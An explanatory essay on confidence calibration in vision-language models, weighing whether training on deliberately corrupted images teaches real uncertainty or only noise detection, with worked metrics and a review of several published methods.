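# Can corrupted training inputs teach AI models real uncertainty, or only how to detect noise?

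## Confidence, calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Some of its answers are wrong, so people who rely on them want each answer to come with a confidence score, the model's estimate from 0% to 100% of how likely the answer is to be right. If these scores were trustworthy, a hospital could send the doubtful scans to a radiologist and let software handle the rest. One way to train a model to give such scores is to damage images on purpose by a known amount of noise, blur or cropping (the corruption level) and teach the model to report lower confidence on the more damaged ones.

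Suppose a model trained this way is shown a photograph of a sheep with heavy noise over the sheep's head, and is asked what is on its ear. It answers "a tag" and says it is 40% sure. The 40% could be an estimate of how likely "a tag" is to be right. It could also come from an estimate of how much noise the picture contains, converted into the confidence level that went with that much noise in training. Nobody could tell which from this photograph. The two estimates differ on a sharp photograph that the model misreads, where a noise estimate gives high confidence in a wrong answer, and on a noisy photograph with an easy question, where it gives low confidence in a right one.

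### Measuring confidence

Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how confident it is. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked the model, with each question, to rate its confidence between 0 and 100%. This method needs only the model's text, so it works with commercial models whose makers do not release the probabilities behind the text. Internal confidence is calculated from those probabilities, which the model assigns to its output tokens, the word pieces that make up its answer. For multiple-choice questions, Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, took the probability that the first token would be each option's letter, rescaled these probabilities to sum to one, and used the largest as the model's confidence. Stated and internal confidence can differ, as the title of *Small Vision-Language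 Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) suggests.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. The usual measure of a mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, usually ten, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers:

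ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured models' stated confidence on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions about undamaged images from many disciplines. OpenAI's o3 had an ECE of 0.047, while GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.321, which means its confidence differed from its accuracy by 32 percentage points on average.

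The error-detection AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which a low ECE does not show. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence assigned at random scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1. The Brier score reflects both calibration and this separation. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

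A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gives confidence 0.9 every time has an ECE of zero, because all its answers fall into one bin where accuracy and confidence are both 0.9. But its confidence is the same for the ten wrong answers as for the right ones, so every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5. The table compares this case with three others.

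| Confidence given, per 100 questions | Right answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every answer | 90 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 on 80 answers (all right), 0.5 on 20 (10 right) | 90 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 on every answer, images now damaged | 60 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 on 50 clean images (45 right), 0.5 on 50 noisy ones (25 right) | 70 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

Constant confidence occurs in practice. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, stayed at about 0.999 on a standard set of questions about photographs. As the third row shows, a constant confidence that happens to match accuracy on clean images becomes far too high once damage lowers accuracy.

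The last row is more relevant to the sheep. That model only checks whether the image is noisy, yet it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.74. Its AUROC is 0.5 on the clean images alone and on the noisy images alone. Pooling images with different amounts of damage therefore raises the AUROC of a model that only detects noise. Reporting results separately for each level of damage removes that advantage. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) does this in its tests of how model size affects confidence.

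Many training methods use squared error, because of the following fact. Let *x* stand for everything on which the model's number can depend, *c* for the number it gives, and *T* for the confidence target, the value that training pulls *c* towards. Write *m* for the average of *T* given *x*. Then

E[(c − T)² | x] = (c − m)² + 2(c − m) · E[m − T | x] + E[(m − T)² | x]

= (c − m)² + Var(T | x)

The middle term vanishes because *m* − *T* averages to zero. The variance does not depend on *c*, so the error is lowest when *c* equals *m*, the conditional mean of the target.

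This holds whatever the target is. With an outcome-based target, *T* is 1 if the model's own answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The squared error is then the Brier score, and the best number to give is the probability of being right. With a level-based target, *T* depends only on the corruption level, not on whether the answer was right. The best number is then the average of *T* over all inputs the model cannot tell apart from the one it was given. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025), for example, ties confidence to the corruption level.

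### What damage does to an input

Statisticians divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however good the model is, because the input does not fully determine the answer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or training could reduce it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines a task as the true relation between inputs and outputs, which can be non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can have several answers. Under this definition, aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of those answers, and epistemic uncertainty is the model's uncertainty about the relation itself.

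Two photographs from Japan in the test set of Borszukovszki and colleagues illustrate the difference. One shows bamboo, and the question is how many trees there are. The trunks are out of view and several visible branches could belong to the same tree, so no amount of training would let a model count them. Ambiguity like this, in an unaltered input, is called natural ambiguity, and researchers usually measure it by how much human annotators disagree. The other photograph shows the Togetsukyo Bridge in Kyoto. A person who knows the bridge can name it, and a model that cannot lacks knowledge that further training could provide.

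Damage mainly adds aleatoric uncertainty. If a random process that ignores the correct answer Y turns a clean image X into a damaged image X′, then H(Y | X′) ≥ H(Y | X), where H measures the uncertainty about the answer that remains after seeing the image. The damage can hide evidence about the answer but never add any. Fauzan and Surya's synthetic fog shows the extreme case. In their formula, the share of light reaching the camera from an object at distance *z* is exp(−3.912 *z*/*V*), where *V* is the visibility range. At their lowest visibility, 1.95 metres, and the median scene depth of 13.8 metres, that share is about one part in a trillion, far less than an ordinary image file can record. The models' accuracy on a four-option question fell to roughly 25%, the same as on a blank grey picture. Even a better model could not improve on that, so 25% is the right confidence.

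The word "mainly" is needed because damage also produces distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. A model can fail on a noisy image whose content a more experienced observer would still make out. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a medical benchmark, consists largely of such images. Three radiologists set its stronger level of damage at the point where diagnosis is hard but still feasible, and reviewers then removed images in which the damage had destroyed the features needed for the answer. A model's extra mistakes on the remaining images are therefore partly due to its training.

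People who ask whether a model knows what it does not know usually mean epistemic uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a winding cliff road, which should detect that its surroundings are unusual. The camera may have a perfect view. A model trained to express uncertainty only on noisy and blurred inputs has had little training for such a situation.

### Graded severity

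The practice of corrupting images at numbered levels of severity comes from robustness testing. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet image collection with 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. The types include several kinds of noise and blur, compression artefacts, and simulated fog, frost and snow. Claudio Michaelis and colleagues extended the scheme to object detection in the same year.

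These levels only rank severity. Level 4 is meant to be worse than level 3, but by no defined amount, and level 3 blur need not be as harmful as level 3 noise. Fauzan and Surya converted the fog levels of ImageNet-C into visibility ranges and obtained medians of 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 metres. Levels 3 and 4 had the same strength setting in the software and differed only in the texture of the haze. The accuracy of the vision-language models they tested varied by 2.2 percentage points across all five levels, compared with 55.4 points across their own fog, which ran down to 1.95 metres. A training method that assigns, say, 20% confidence to "severity 5" would therefore teach a model to give low confidence on ImageNet-C fog images for which most models are almost perfectly accurate. Setting levels by expert judgement, as Liu and colleagues did with their radiologists, ties the scale to something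 that matters for the task, but it takes considerable labour.

### Confidence on damaged images

Borszukovszki and colleagues used this scheme to test stated confidence in three commercial models, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. They applied Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression at five severities to the images in three small question sets: 36 easy questions about everyday photographs, 29 deliberately tricky ones about scenes in Japan, and 13 counting tasks. Because the questions were open-ended, they checked the more than 3,700 answers by hand.

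On the easy questions, accuracy declined slightly as damage increased, while confidence stayed nearly level. Average confidence exceeded accuracy for every model, corruption and severity. On the tricky questions, accuracy was lower and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened noticeably. A linear fit of ECE against severity explained 68% to 95% of the variation in ECE on the tricky questions, compared with 11% to 93% on the easy ones. These percentages measure how regular the rise was, not how steep. The individual values are rough because each condition had only 36 or 29 questions, but ECE consistently rose with severity. Most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, regardless of the damage to the image. In the counting tasks, the models had to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true number. In most conditions, the range contained it less than 25% of the time,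 even on undamaged photographs.

In individual cases, the models' confidence changed as the images got worse, but too little. Asked where the bridge photograph was taken, Claude gave the right place with 90% confidence on the clean image. As the blur increased, its confidence fell to 80%, 75% and 70%, and its answers became vaguer but stayed correct. At severity 4 it wrongly placed the scene at Lake Como in Italy, with 75% confidence. GPT-4 Vision, asked what was on a sheep, identified the ear tag on the clean image with 95% confidence. With noise added, it reported nothing unusual at severities 2 and 3, with 95% and 100% confidence, and a blue blanket at severity 4, with 90%. Only at severity 5 did it decline to identify anything, giving 30% confidence and commenting at length on the distorted, noisy image. This is a real example of the sheep problem described at the beginning, because the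 30% is equally consistent with a model that judges its own chances of being right and one that has noticed the noise.

Refusals complicate the ECE figures because the experimenters counted them as neither right nor wrong and recorded no confidence for them. A model that refuses the hardest images therefore keeps its most likely errors out of its score. GPT-4 Vision refused far more often than the other two models on blurred images and had the lowest ECE. But on easy questions with Gaussian noise, all three refused about equally often and their ECE still differed, so refusals do not explain all of the difference. Refusals were rare in the counting tasks. In 208 attempts each, GPT-4 Vision refused nine times, Gemini twice and Claude never.

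The models' refusals seemed to depend on whether they recognised the damage. They were more likely to notice heavy blur and decline to answer. They often took Gaussian noise for part of the scene, and in some cases described a noisy photograph as a pointillist painting, made up of small coloured dots. These models therefore partly lacked the skill of detecting corruption, and teaching it would have improved their calibration even without giving them any insight into their own errors. Borszukovszki and colleagues point to training on human ratings as the cause of the overconfidence, because it tends to reward answers that sound sure, but they did not test this explanation.

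All three models are several generations old. Later tests of other models find much the same pattern, with one partial exception. Liu and colleagues ran 40 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on nearly 25,000 questions about medical images, and report that overconfidence grew with the severity of the damage to the images. They describe an accuracy collapse, but accuracy fell by an average of only about three percentage points across their two levels of damage. They measured confidence by asking each question ten times and checking how well the answers agreed, not by using a stated or internal measure, so a model that repeats one mistake ten times counts as fully confident. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026) points out that the models also had no option to decline to answer.

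Fauzan and Surya's fog experiment, which tested five small open models, shows the clearest failure. At 1.95 metres of visibility, with accuracy at chance, four of the five still had average internal confidence between 0.68 and 0.84 and average stated confidence between 0.61 and 1.00. The fifth produced no usable stated confidence, and its internal confidence was low throughout and fell along with accuracy. When the experimenters told two of the confident models to give a low number if the image was too unclear, their stated confidence in the densest fog was 0.96 and 0.90. Yet when the list of options included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the four confident models chose it for 85% to 97% of the questions at 7.8 metres. On yes-or-no questions about the same objects, they almost never chose it and answered "No" instead.

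*The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) combined damaged images with misleading retrieved text. The accuracy of four open models fell from 92–94% to 41–60%, with an ECE between 0.156 and 0.303. The misleading text did more harm than the blur. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 models on videos of physical events whose outcomes could not be determined from the visible evidence, and found that the models rarely declined to answer.

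The newest commercial models are a partial exception. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, showed 27 open and six commercial models a few sample questions at a given level of damage and asked how many of 100 such questions they would answer correctly. They compared each model's predicted loss of accuracy with its actual loss, using the average loss of the other models as a baseline prediction. On blur, noise, compression and occlusion, the open models' predictions were on average 15 points further from the actual loss than the baseline was, while those of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were only two and three points further. Unexpectedly, 23 of 25 open models overestimated their loss under blur. They often predicted that accuracy would fall to zero, although guessing alone would have kept it higher on multiple-choice questions.

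A model's forecast of its accuracy on 100 questions, made before it has tried any of them, differs from its confidence in a single answer. A model could forecast well if it had learned how much blur usually lowers accuracy, even if it couldn't tell which of its answers the blur had made wrong.

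## The case that corrupted inputs teach uncertainty

Teaching a model confidence by example requires inputs whose right confidence is known, and these are scarce. Most image datasets list one answer per question as if it were certain. Measuring natural ambiguity takes several annotators per image, and they will agree on most photographs. The model's own mistakes are another source of examples, but somebody has to grade the answers, and a good model makes few mistakes.

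Corrupting inputs can supply training examples that deserve low confidence when such examples are scarce. From one clear photograph with a known answer, a short program can make twenty copies with more and more noise, each containing less evidence for the answer and so deserving lower confidence. To give the right confidence for each copy, a model has to respond to something in the picture that varies with the noise. Supporters of the method expect this to be how well the model can see the thing it is asked about. If they are right, a model trained only on noisy pictures would also be unsure what was on a sheep's ear when fog or a fence post hid it, because the model would have learned to link weak evidence with low confidence.

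The last step is the doubtful one, because the same training examples also fit a simpler rule: give low confidence to noisy images. Supporters therefore need evidence from images without added noise. Noise detection alone wouldn't help a model on those images, so more accurate confidence there would suggest that it has learned something more general.

### Noise at the edge of the training data

Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, made the claim about generalisation explicit. They wanted to stop neural networks from making confident predictions about inputs unlike any in their training data. Nobody can train a network on all such inputs, since there is no limit to them. Their hypothesis was that it is enough to teach high uncertainty near the boundary of the training data, and that the effect will then spread to everything beyond. Noise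 is a cheap way to reach the boundary: one takes a training input *x* and adds a random amount to each of its values, which gives a noised input *x̃*. The network then minimises

L = −E[ln p(y | x)] + γ · E[KL(wide(y | x̃) ‖ p(y | x̃))]

The first term fits the network to the ordinary training data. The second uses KL, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to pull the network's prediction for the noised input towards a wide distribution. The weight γ sets the strength of this pull. Hafner and colleagues centred the wide distribution on the true answer, so the network still learned to predict the right value from a noised input, but with less certainty.

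Unlike the noise on the sheep's ear, the noise here is meant to make an input unfamiliar, such as a flight record with an odd combination of values. The network should be uncertain about such an input because its training data contained nothing similar. In the main model, the second term acted only on the part of the network that represents epistemic uncertainty, while a separate output estimated the random scatter in the data. If the hypothesis holds, corruption can teach a model about the limits of its knowledge, which is more than most methods that damage images are designed to do.

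The first test used a sine curve with random scatter, with training data in only two bands of the input range. Without the noise term, an ordinary network and a Bayesian one (which keeps a range of plausible values for its weights) were both overconfident outside the bands. Adding the term made the Bayesian network's uncertainty grow smoothly in those regions.

The second test was to predict flight delays in minutes from eight variables. The networks started with ten labelled flights, and ten more were repeatedly added from a pool of 700,000. The flights added were those for which the network's uncertainty was high and its estimate of random scatter was low. This method works well only if the uncertainty is informative. On 100,000 later flights, the networks trained with the noise term had much better scores on a measure that penalises confident errors. The Bayesian network's prediction error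 was also lower with the noise term at every noise level tested. The benefit disappeared when training used all 700,000 labels at once. The error was then 24.71 minutes with the noise term and 24.59 without it.

These results support the hypothesis that uncertainty spreads, but they do not show that the networks learned anything beyond detecting noise. One of the networks was an explicit noise detector, with an extra output trained to tell original inputs from noised ones. It made a wide prediction whenever this output indicated noise. It also avoided overconfidence on the sine curve and did better than the ordinary network on the flight data. Such a detector may be enough when there are so few variables, because random noise moves a training point in most of the directions in which a new input could differ. In images, however, independent noise on each pixel always gives the same grainy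 look and never produces an unfamiliar animal or a street seen from an odd angle. Hafner and colleagues left image classification to future work and suggested correlated noise for it, such as blends of two images.

### Confidence Calibration through Semantic Perturbation

Yunpu Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to the confidence that vision-language models state. Their paper, *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, introduces a method called Confidence Calibration through Semantic Perturbation (CSP). They had noticed that these models often rely on which words usually occur together, and so report objects that are not in the image. CSP is meant to make confidence depend on the pixels of the object in question.

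The training data start from an existing collection of images with questions and answers. A small language model picks out the most important noun from each question and answer, for example "steak". GroundingDINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, draws a box around the steak, and the segmentation model SAM turns the box into a mask *m*, which is 1 on the steak's pixels and 0 elsewhere. The program then draws a confidence label *c* between 0% and 100% and converts it into a whole number of noise steps:

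T = T_max × (1 − c/100)

A label of 100% means no noise and a label of 0% means the maximum. Each step shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds some Gaussian noise, as in the training of image generators. If *g* is the strength of one step and ε is standard Gaussian noise, the image after *T* steps is

v_T = (1 − g)^(T/2) · v_0 + √(1 − (1 − g)^T) · ε

Finally, the program uses the mask m to paste the noised pixels into the original picture, computing m · v_T + (1 − m) · v_0. This leaves noise on the steak but not on the plate.

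The number of steps falls linearly as *c* rises, but the visible signal changes exponentially. If 1% of the original signal is left at a label of 0%, then 10% is left at 50% and about 40% at 80%. The label is set only by the level of corruption, and nothing in the procedure checks that a model is right half the time on images labeled 50%.

The model then learns to state *c*. Its prompt says that a language model was asked a certain question and gave a certain answer, and asks how certain it is about that answer on a scale from 1% to 100%. Zhao and colleagues chose this third-person wording because models gave inflated ratings when asked about their own answers. After one round of ordinary fine-tuning comes a round of preference training with a method called SimPO, which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. The preferred response is *c* and the rejected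 one is 100% minus *c*. The loss for one example is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l) − λ )

Here π is the probability the model gives a response, *y_w* is the preferred response, *y_l* the rejected one, |y| is a response's length in tokens, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They set β to 2 and the margin λ to 1.

When the label is 90%, the model learns to prefer "90%" to "10%". When the label is 50%, the two responses are identical, so the first two terms cancel whatever the model does. The loss stays at log(1 + e), about 1.31, so the model learns nothing from the example. A label of 55% trains the model to prefer "55%" to "45%" just as a label of 100% trains it to prefer "100%" to "0%", because the formula doesn't account for how far apart the numbers are. Training also never compares 90% with 70%. The preference stage therefore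 mainly teaches the model which side of 50% to choose, which suits a test with yes-or-no questions better than it suits fine calibration.

### CSP on undamaged images

Zhao and colleagues tested four open models on two benchmarks with unaltered images. POPE's questions are about whether a given object is in the picture. Its makers chose the absent objects differently for each of its three question sets: at random, from common objects, or from objects that tend to appear with those in the picture (the adversarial set). Zhao and colleagues also used two sets of questions from AMBER, one about objects' attributes and one about relations between objects. The table gives simple averages over the five sets.

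| Model | "Accuracy" before CSP | after | ECE before CSP | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| InternVL2 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The ECE fell in all 20 combinations of model and question set, although none of the test images contained added noise. This supports the view that corrupted inputs teach uncertainty. A plausible explanation is that training made the answer "steak" doubtful when the steak was barely visible. If a POPE question is about a dog that is not in the picture, the model also lacks visual evidence for "yes", so that answer becomes doubtful for the same reason.

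The accuracy column is less impressive than it looks, because it shows how often a model gave its highest confidence rating to the correct answer, not how often it answered correctly when asked. Guessing on yes-or-no questions gives 0.5, but Qwen2-VL scored 0.04 on two of the POPE sets before training. Poor vision does not explain this, since the model got 86% right when it simply answered the questions in MME, a general benchmark. Ties are a more likely cause. A model that gives 100% to both "yes" and "no" has no highest-rated answer, and Zhao and colleagues do not say how they counted such cases. If ties count as wrong, a model that almost always gives both answers 100% scores close to zero, and it could reach 0.5 by giving the two answers different numbers at random. The trained models should therefore be compared with 0.5 rather than with their scores before training. Three of them scored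 10 to 29 points above 0.5 on every question set. Phi-3.5-vision beat 0.5 on four sets but scored 0.40 on the relation questions.

The other figures are consistent with this explanation. On AMBER's attribute questions, Qwen-VL had an ECE of 0.4732 and a Brier score of 0.4731 before training, about what a model would score if it gave 100% to every answer and got 47% of them wrong. Training lowered the Brier score to 0.2778, a large improvement, but a model that gave 50% to every answer would do better, at 0.25. Both Qwen models still had an ECE of about 0.4, so their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by about 40 points on average. InternVL2 ended with the lowest ECE but also started with the lowest. AUROC improved for all four models on the attribute questions, which suggests that training made them better at ranking answers but didn't make their percentages usable as they stand.

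To find which parts of CSP matter, Zhao and colleagues trained variants of Qwen2-VL and tested them on the adversarial POPE questions. Fine-tuning alone gave moderate gains. Preference training alone gave almost none, as did both stages together on images without noise. Noise over the whole image did not improve calibration either. This result favours the view that CSP teaches more than noise detection. If any link between noise and low confidence were enough, whole-image noise should have worked too. It seems to matter that the noise covers the object in question.

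A further variant would have tested this more directly by putting noise on the plate, asking about the steak, and setting the confidence target at 100%. In CSP's training data, the noise always covers the queried object, so the model never has to work out whether the noise affects the answer. It could do well in this training just by looking for a noisy patch anywhere in the picture.

Another finding in CSP's favour is that the rank correlation between stated and internal confidence rose for every model on every question set, even though the training did not target internal confidence. For Qwen2-VL on the attribute questions, it rose from −0.10 to 0.53. Part of the rise is probably due to the models no longer giving nearly the same number every time, since a constant cannot correlate with anything. But if stated confidence reflected only visible noise, it would have been unlikely to move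 closer to the model's own probabilities on clean images. The gains were uneven, however, and Qwen-VL's correlations remained below 0.3.

A newer method with a similar design had less success on undamaged images. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen2.5-VL-7B for a large difference in internal confidence between a clean image and a copy with noise on its most relevant parts. A second part of the reward favoured high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. Training made the model far more sensitive to noise, which reduced its confidence by 1.39 on their scale, compared with 0.32 before. But on unaltered images from a set of difficult maths problems, the ECE fell only from 0.65 to 0.62 and the AUROC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and the model was still badly overconfident. Even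 this small improvement may come from the second part of the reward, which doesn't involve noise.

### Softer labels for smaller crops

Image classifiers allow a simpler test, because a classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top class. Engineers usually train classifiers with data augmentation, which means altering copies of each image (cropping, rotating, recolouring) and keeping the original label. If a crop leaves only a corner of the picture, training still pushes the network towards certainty about an object that may not be in the crop.

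Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, lowered the label's confidence as the crop became more severe. They took the shape of the curve from a study of human vision by Hanlin Tang and colleagues, in which people sorted partly hidden objects into five classes. People remained accurate until about half of the object was hidden, and then their accuracy fell quickly to chance. If *v* is the visible share of the image and *p*_min is the accuracy of guessing, the confidence target is

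p = 1 − (1 − p_min)(1 − v)^k

With *k* = 2, the curve resembles the human one. For a task with 100 classes, the target probability for the correct class is 95% when 77% of the image is visible, 75% when half is visible, and 37% when a fifth is. The remaining probability is divided equally among the other classes.

The softer labels made more severe crops useful. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a standard network trained with mild crops had an error rate of 20.8%. Much more severe crops with full-confidence labels raised the error rate by 2.2 percentage points, while severe crops with softened labels lowered it to 18.3%.

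Calibration improved too. On ImageNet, soft cropping alone reduced the ECE of a ResNet-50, a common classifier, from 5.1% to 3.2%. On ImageNet-V2, a separate and harder set of test images, its ECE fell from 9.9% to 3.2%. On CIFAR-100, the ECE of a different network fell from 4.9% to 1.8%, but this network was also trained with a second augmentation method, so the softer labels may account for only part of the drop.

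The ImageNet-V2 result is probably the best evidence in this line of work, since the images are new, undamaged and harder than those the network trained on. But softened labels also make a network less confident in general, and that alone could explain the result, because the standard network was too confident on both sets. If we assume for simplicity that its whole ECE was due to overconfidence, subtracting seven points from every confidence score would turn excesses of 5.1 and 9.9 points into gaps of about two and three points, close to what soft cropping achieved. A network could do this without distinguishing hard images from easy ones. Ruling this out would require the AUROC, or a comparison with ordinary label smoothing, which lowers the confidence of every label by the same amount. Liu, Yan and colleagues made that comparison for error rates (label smoothing reached 19.5% on CIFAR-100)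 but not for calibration.

They also list the assumptions behind their curve. One is that every original label deserves 100% confidence, so an uncropped photograph teaches the network to be certain even if its content is ambiguous. Another is that a single curve fits all images. They point out that people may recognise a mostly hidden tiger by its stripes, but a barely visible cloak could be almost any garment.

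### Which confidence goes with which level

A curve based on people's performance with hidden objects need not suit a network, and it certainly need not suit rotation or noise. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, replaced the fixed curve with measurements of the network itself. Their method, AutoLabel, keeps a separate confidence target for each type and strength of alteration. After each round of training, it applies the same alteration to images held back from training and compares the network's confidence with its accuracy:

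new target = old target − α × ECE × sign(confidence − accuracy)

If the network is on average 80% confident about strongly rotated images but right on only 70% of them, the target for that strength of rotation goes down. If it is underconfident, the target goes up. The constant α sets the size of the change, and the target never falls below the measured accuracy.

Qin and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with five alterations, including rotation and shearing. Compared with full-confidence labels, AutoLabel improved both accuracy and ECE on the clean test images, and it helped even more on images with 17 types of corruption not used in training. This is good evidence that well-chosen labels matter. A program can easily produce any level of damage, but the right confidence for that level has to be measured, which AutoLabel does by checking the network's answers. AutoLabel still sets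 targets by level, so every image rotated by the same amount gets the same target.

*Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of drawing the curve for many types of alteration. The first used people's accuracy in published experiments, which exist for rotation, contrast, noise, blur and occlusion but not for changes such as reducing the number of colour levels. The second used the decline in another classifier's accuracy as the alteration grew stronger. The third used the similarity between the altered image and the original, calculated with five standard measures. The fourth used a simple power curve like the one in Soft Augmentation, with several choices of steepness and lowest confidence.

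The four approaches gave very different curves for the same rotation. None of the similarity measures gave sensible results for all alterations. Some tracked human accuracy for geometric changes and others worked better for colour, so Siedel and colleagues dropped the similarity measures before training any models. The designer of such a method therefore has considerable freedom to choose what confidence to teach, even for a single, well-defined type of damage.

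In training, softened labels often helped when the images had only one type of alteration. They raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.6% to 78.0% with random crops, and from 75.7% to 76.2% with random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle. With noise, the gains were small and inconsistent. Combining softened labels with random crops also lowered accuracy on a standard set of corrupted test images from 46.1% to 43.5%.

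The gains vanished when the researchers mixed many types of alteration. TrivialAugment, a widely used method, picks one of 14 alterations and a strength at random for each image. With full-confidence labels, it gave 80.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The best version with softened labels gave 80.4%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs, and the version with Soft Augmentation's curve gave 79.7%. When the researchers added the alterations one at a time, the benefit of soft labels shrank and then turned into a loss, especially on corrupted test images. Softening labels for only the three alterations that had gained most did not help either. They concluded that soft labels are worth using only when one type of alteration dominates the training data.

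This result is a smaller problem than it first appears for the idea that corruption teaches a general lesson about weak evidence, because Siedel and colleagues measured accuracy on clean and corrupted images, not calibration. A network that sees many kinds of damage should learn that lesson best, but soft labels could make its confidence more trustworthy without raising its accuracy. The experiments don't show whether the networks trained on mixed damage were better or worse calibrated. Siedel and colleagues' explanation also concerns accuracy. They suggest that a varied mix of alterations already prevents overfitting, and that labels that are too soft may keep a network from learning to recognise objects despite the damage.

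### Leaving out what people cannot read

A model can express uncertainty without giving a percentage, by leaving a gap where text is illegible, as a clerk might when copying a stained form. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to do this with damaged documents. Models often invent the missing text instead, which is a serious fault when the document is a prescription or an identity card.

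They sorted the characters in artificially damaged documents into three groups. The model should copy legible characters exactly. It should also copy characters that are partly covered but that a person could still recognise, while marking them as damaged in its reasoning. For characters that nobody could recognise, it should leave a space. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning. The reward is a weighted sum of three similarity scores, for the clear characters, the unclear ones and the final answer. Each score compares the model's text with the target text:

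similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other ÷ length of the longer text)

To test the trained model, He and colleagues built KIE-HVQA, a benchmark of 400 questions about damaged receipts, cards and other documents. The model scored 58.1 out of 100 on average, compared with 21.5 before training, 30.2 for GPT-4o and 35.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On unclear characters, it scored 61.3 and GPT-4o scored 36.1. The reward for unclear characters was important, since a version rewarded only for clear ones scored 44.2 on the unclear ones. Training hardly changed the model's ordinary reading ability. On three groups of questions from a standard text-reading benchmark, it scored 180, 179 and 183 points, compared with 181, 181 and 182 before training.

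The gap between the trained model and the others is partly due to the task's format. GPT-4o scored only 22.8 on the clear characters, lower than on the unclear ones, although it was not far behind the trained model on the standard benchmark. This is probably because it had not practised the unusual task of sorting characters by legibility. Fine-tuning on worked examples alone brought the trained model to 52.2, and reinforcement learning added the last six points. The damage was simulated, and He and colleagues relied partly on other AI models to judge which characters were still visible, so the benchmark may include those models' mistakes.

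Leaving a blank is also not quite the same as estimating the chance of being wrong. Suppose a black bar hides the 7 in the identity number 4471. The target text is "44", a space and "1", so a model that guesses "7" gets a similarity of 0.75 instead of 1, even though the guess is correct. This is sensible for a digit, since nine out of ten guesses would be wrong. But He and colleagues illustrate their rules with the word "Beautiful", in which two letters are completely covered. Readers can infer the missing letters with near certainty from the rest of the word, yet the model still earns more reward for leaving a gap.

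## The case that they teach only corruption detection

In most of these methods, a program can calculate the confidence target before the model answers. The argument against them is that training on such a target cannot reward a model for knowing which of its own answers are wrong. Part of this argument is a mathematical result about the loss. The rest, which is less certain, concerns what neural networks tend to learn when several rules fit their training data.

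### What a level-based target rewards

Let *x* be everything the model receives: the damaged image, the question and the answer it has to rate. Let *c* be the level-based target and *ĉ* the confidence the model gives. As the first section showed, squared error is lowest when *ĉ* is the average of the target given the input:

ĉ = E[c | x] = Σ c · P(c | x)

Bayes' rule splits up the probability in this sum:

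P(c | x) = P(c) · P(x | c) ÷ P(x)

P(c) is how often the program picks each target. P(x | c) is how likely the program is to produce this input given that target, which depends on the collection of clean photographs and on the noise. P(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. None of these terms depends on the model's ability, so the best output in CSP is an estimate of the number of noise steps, converted into a percentage.

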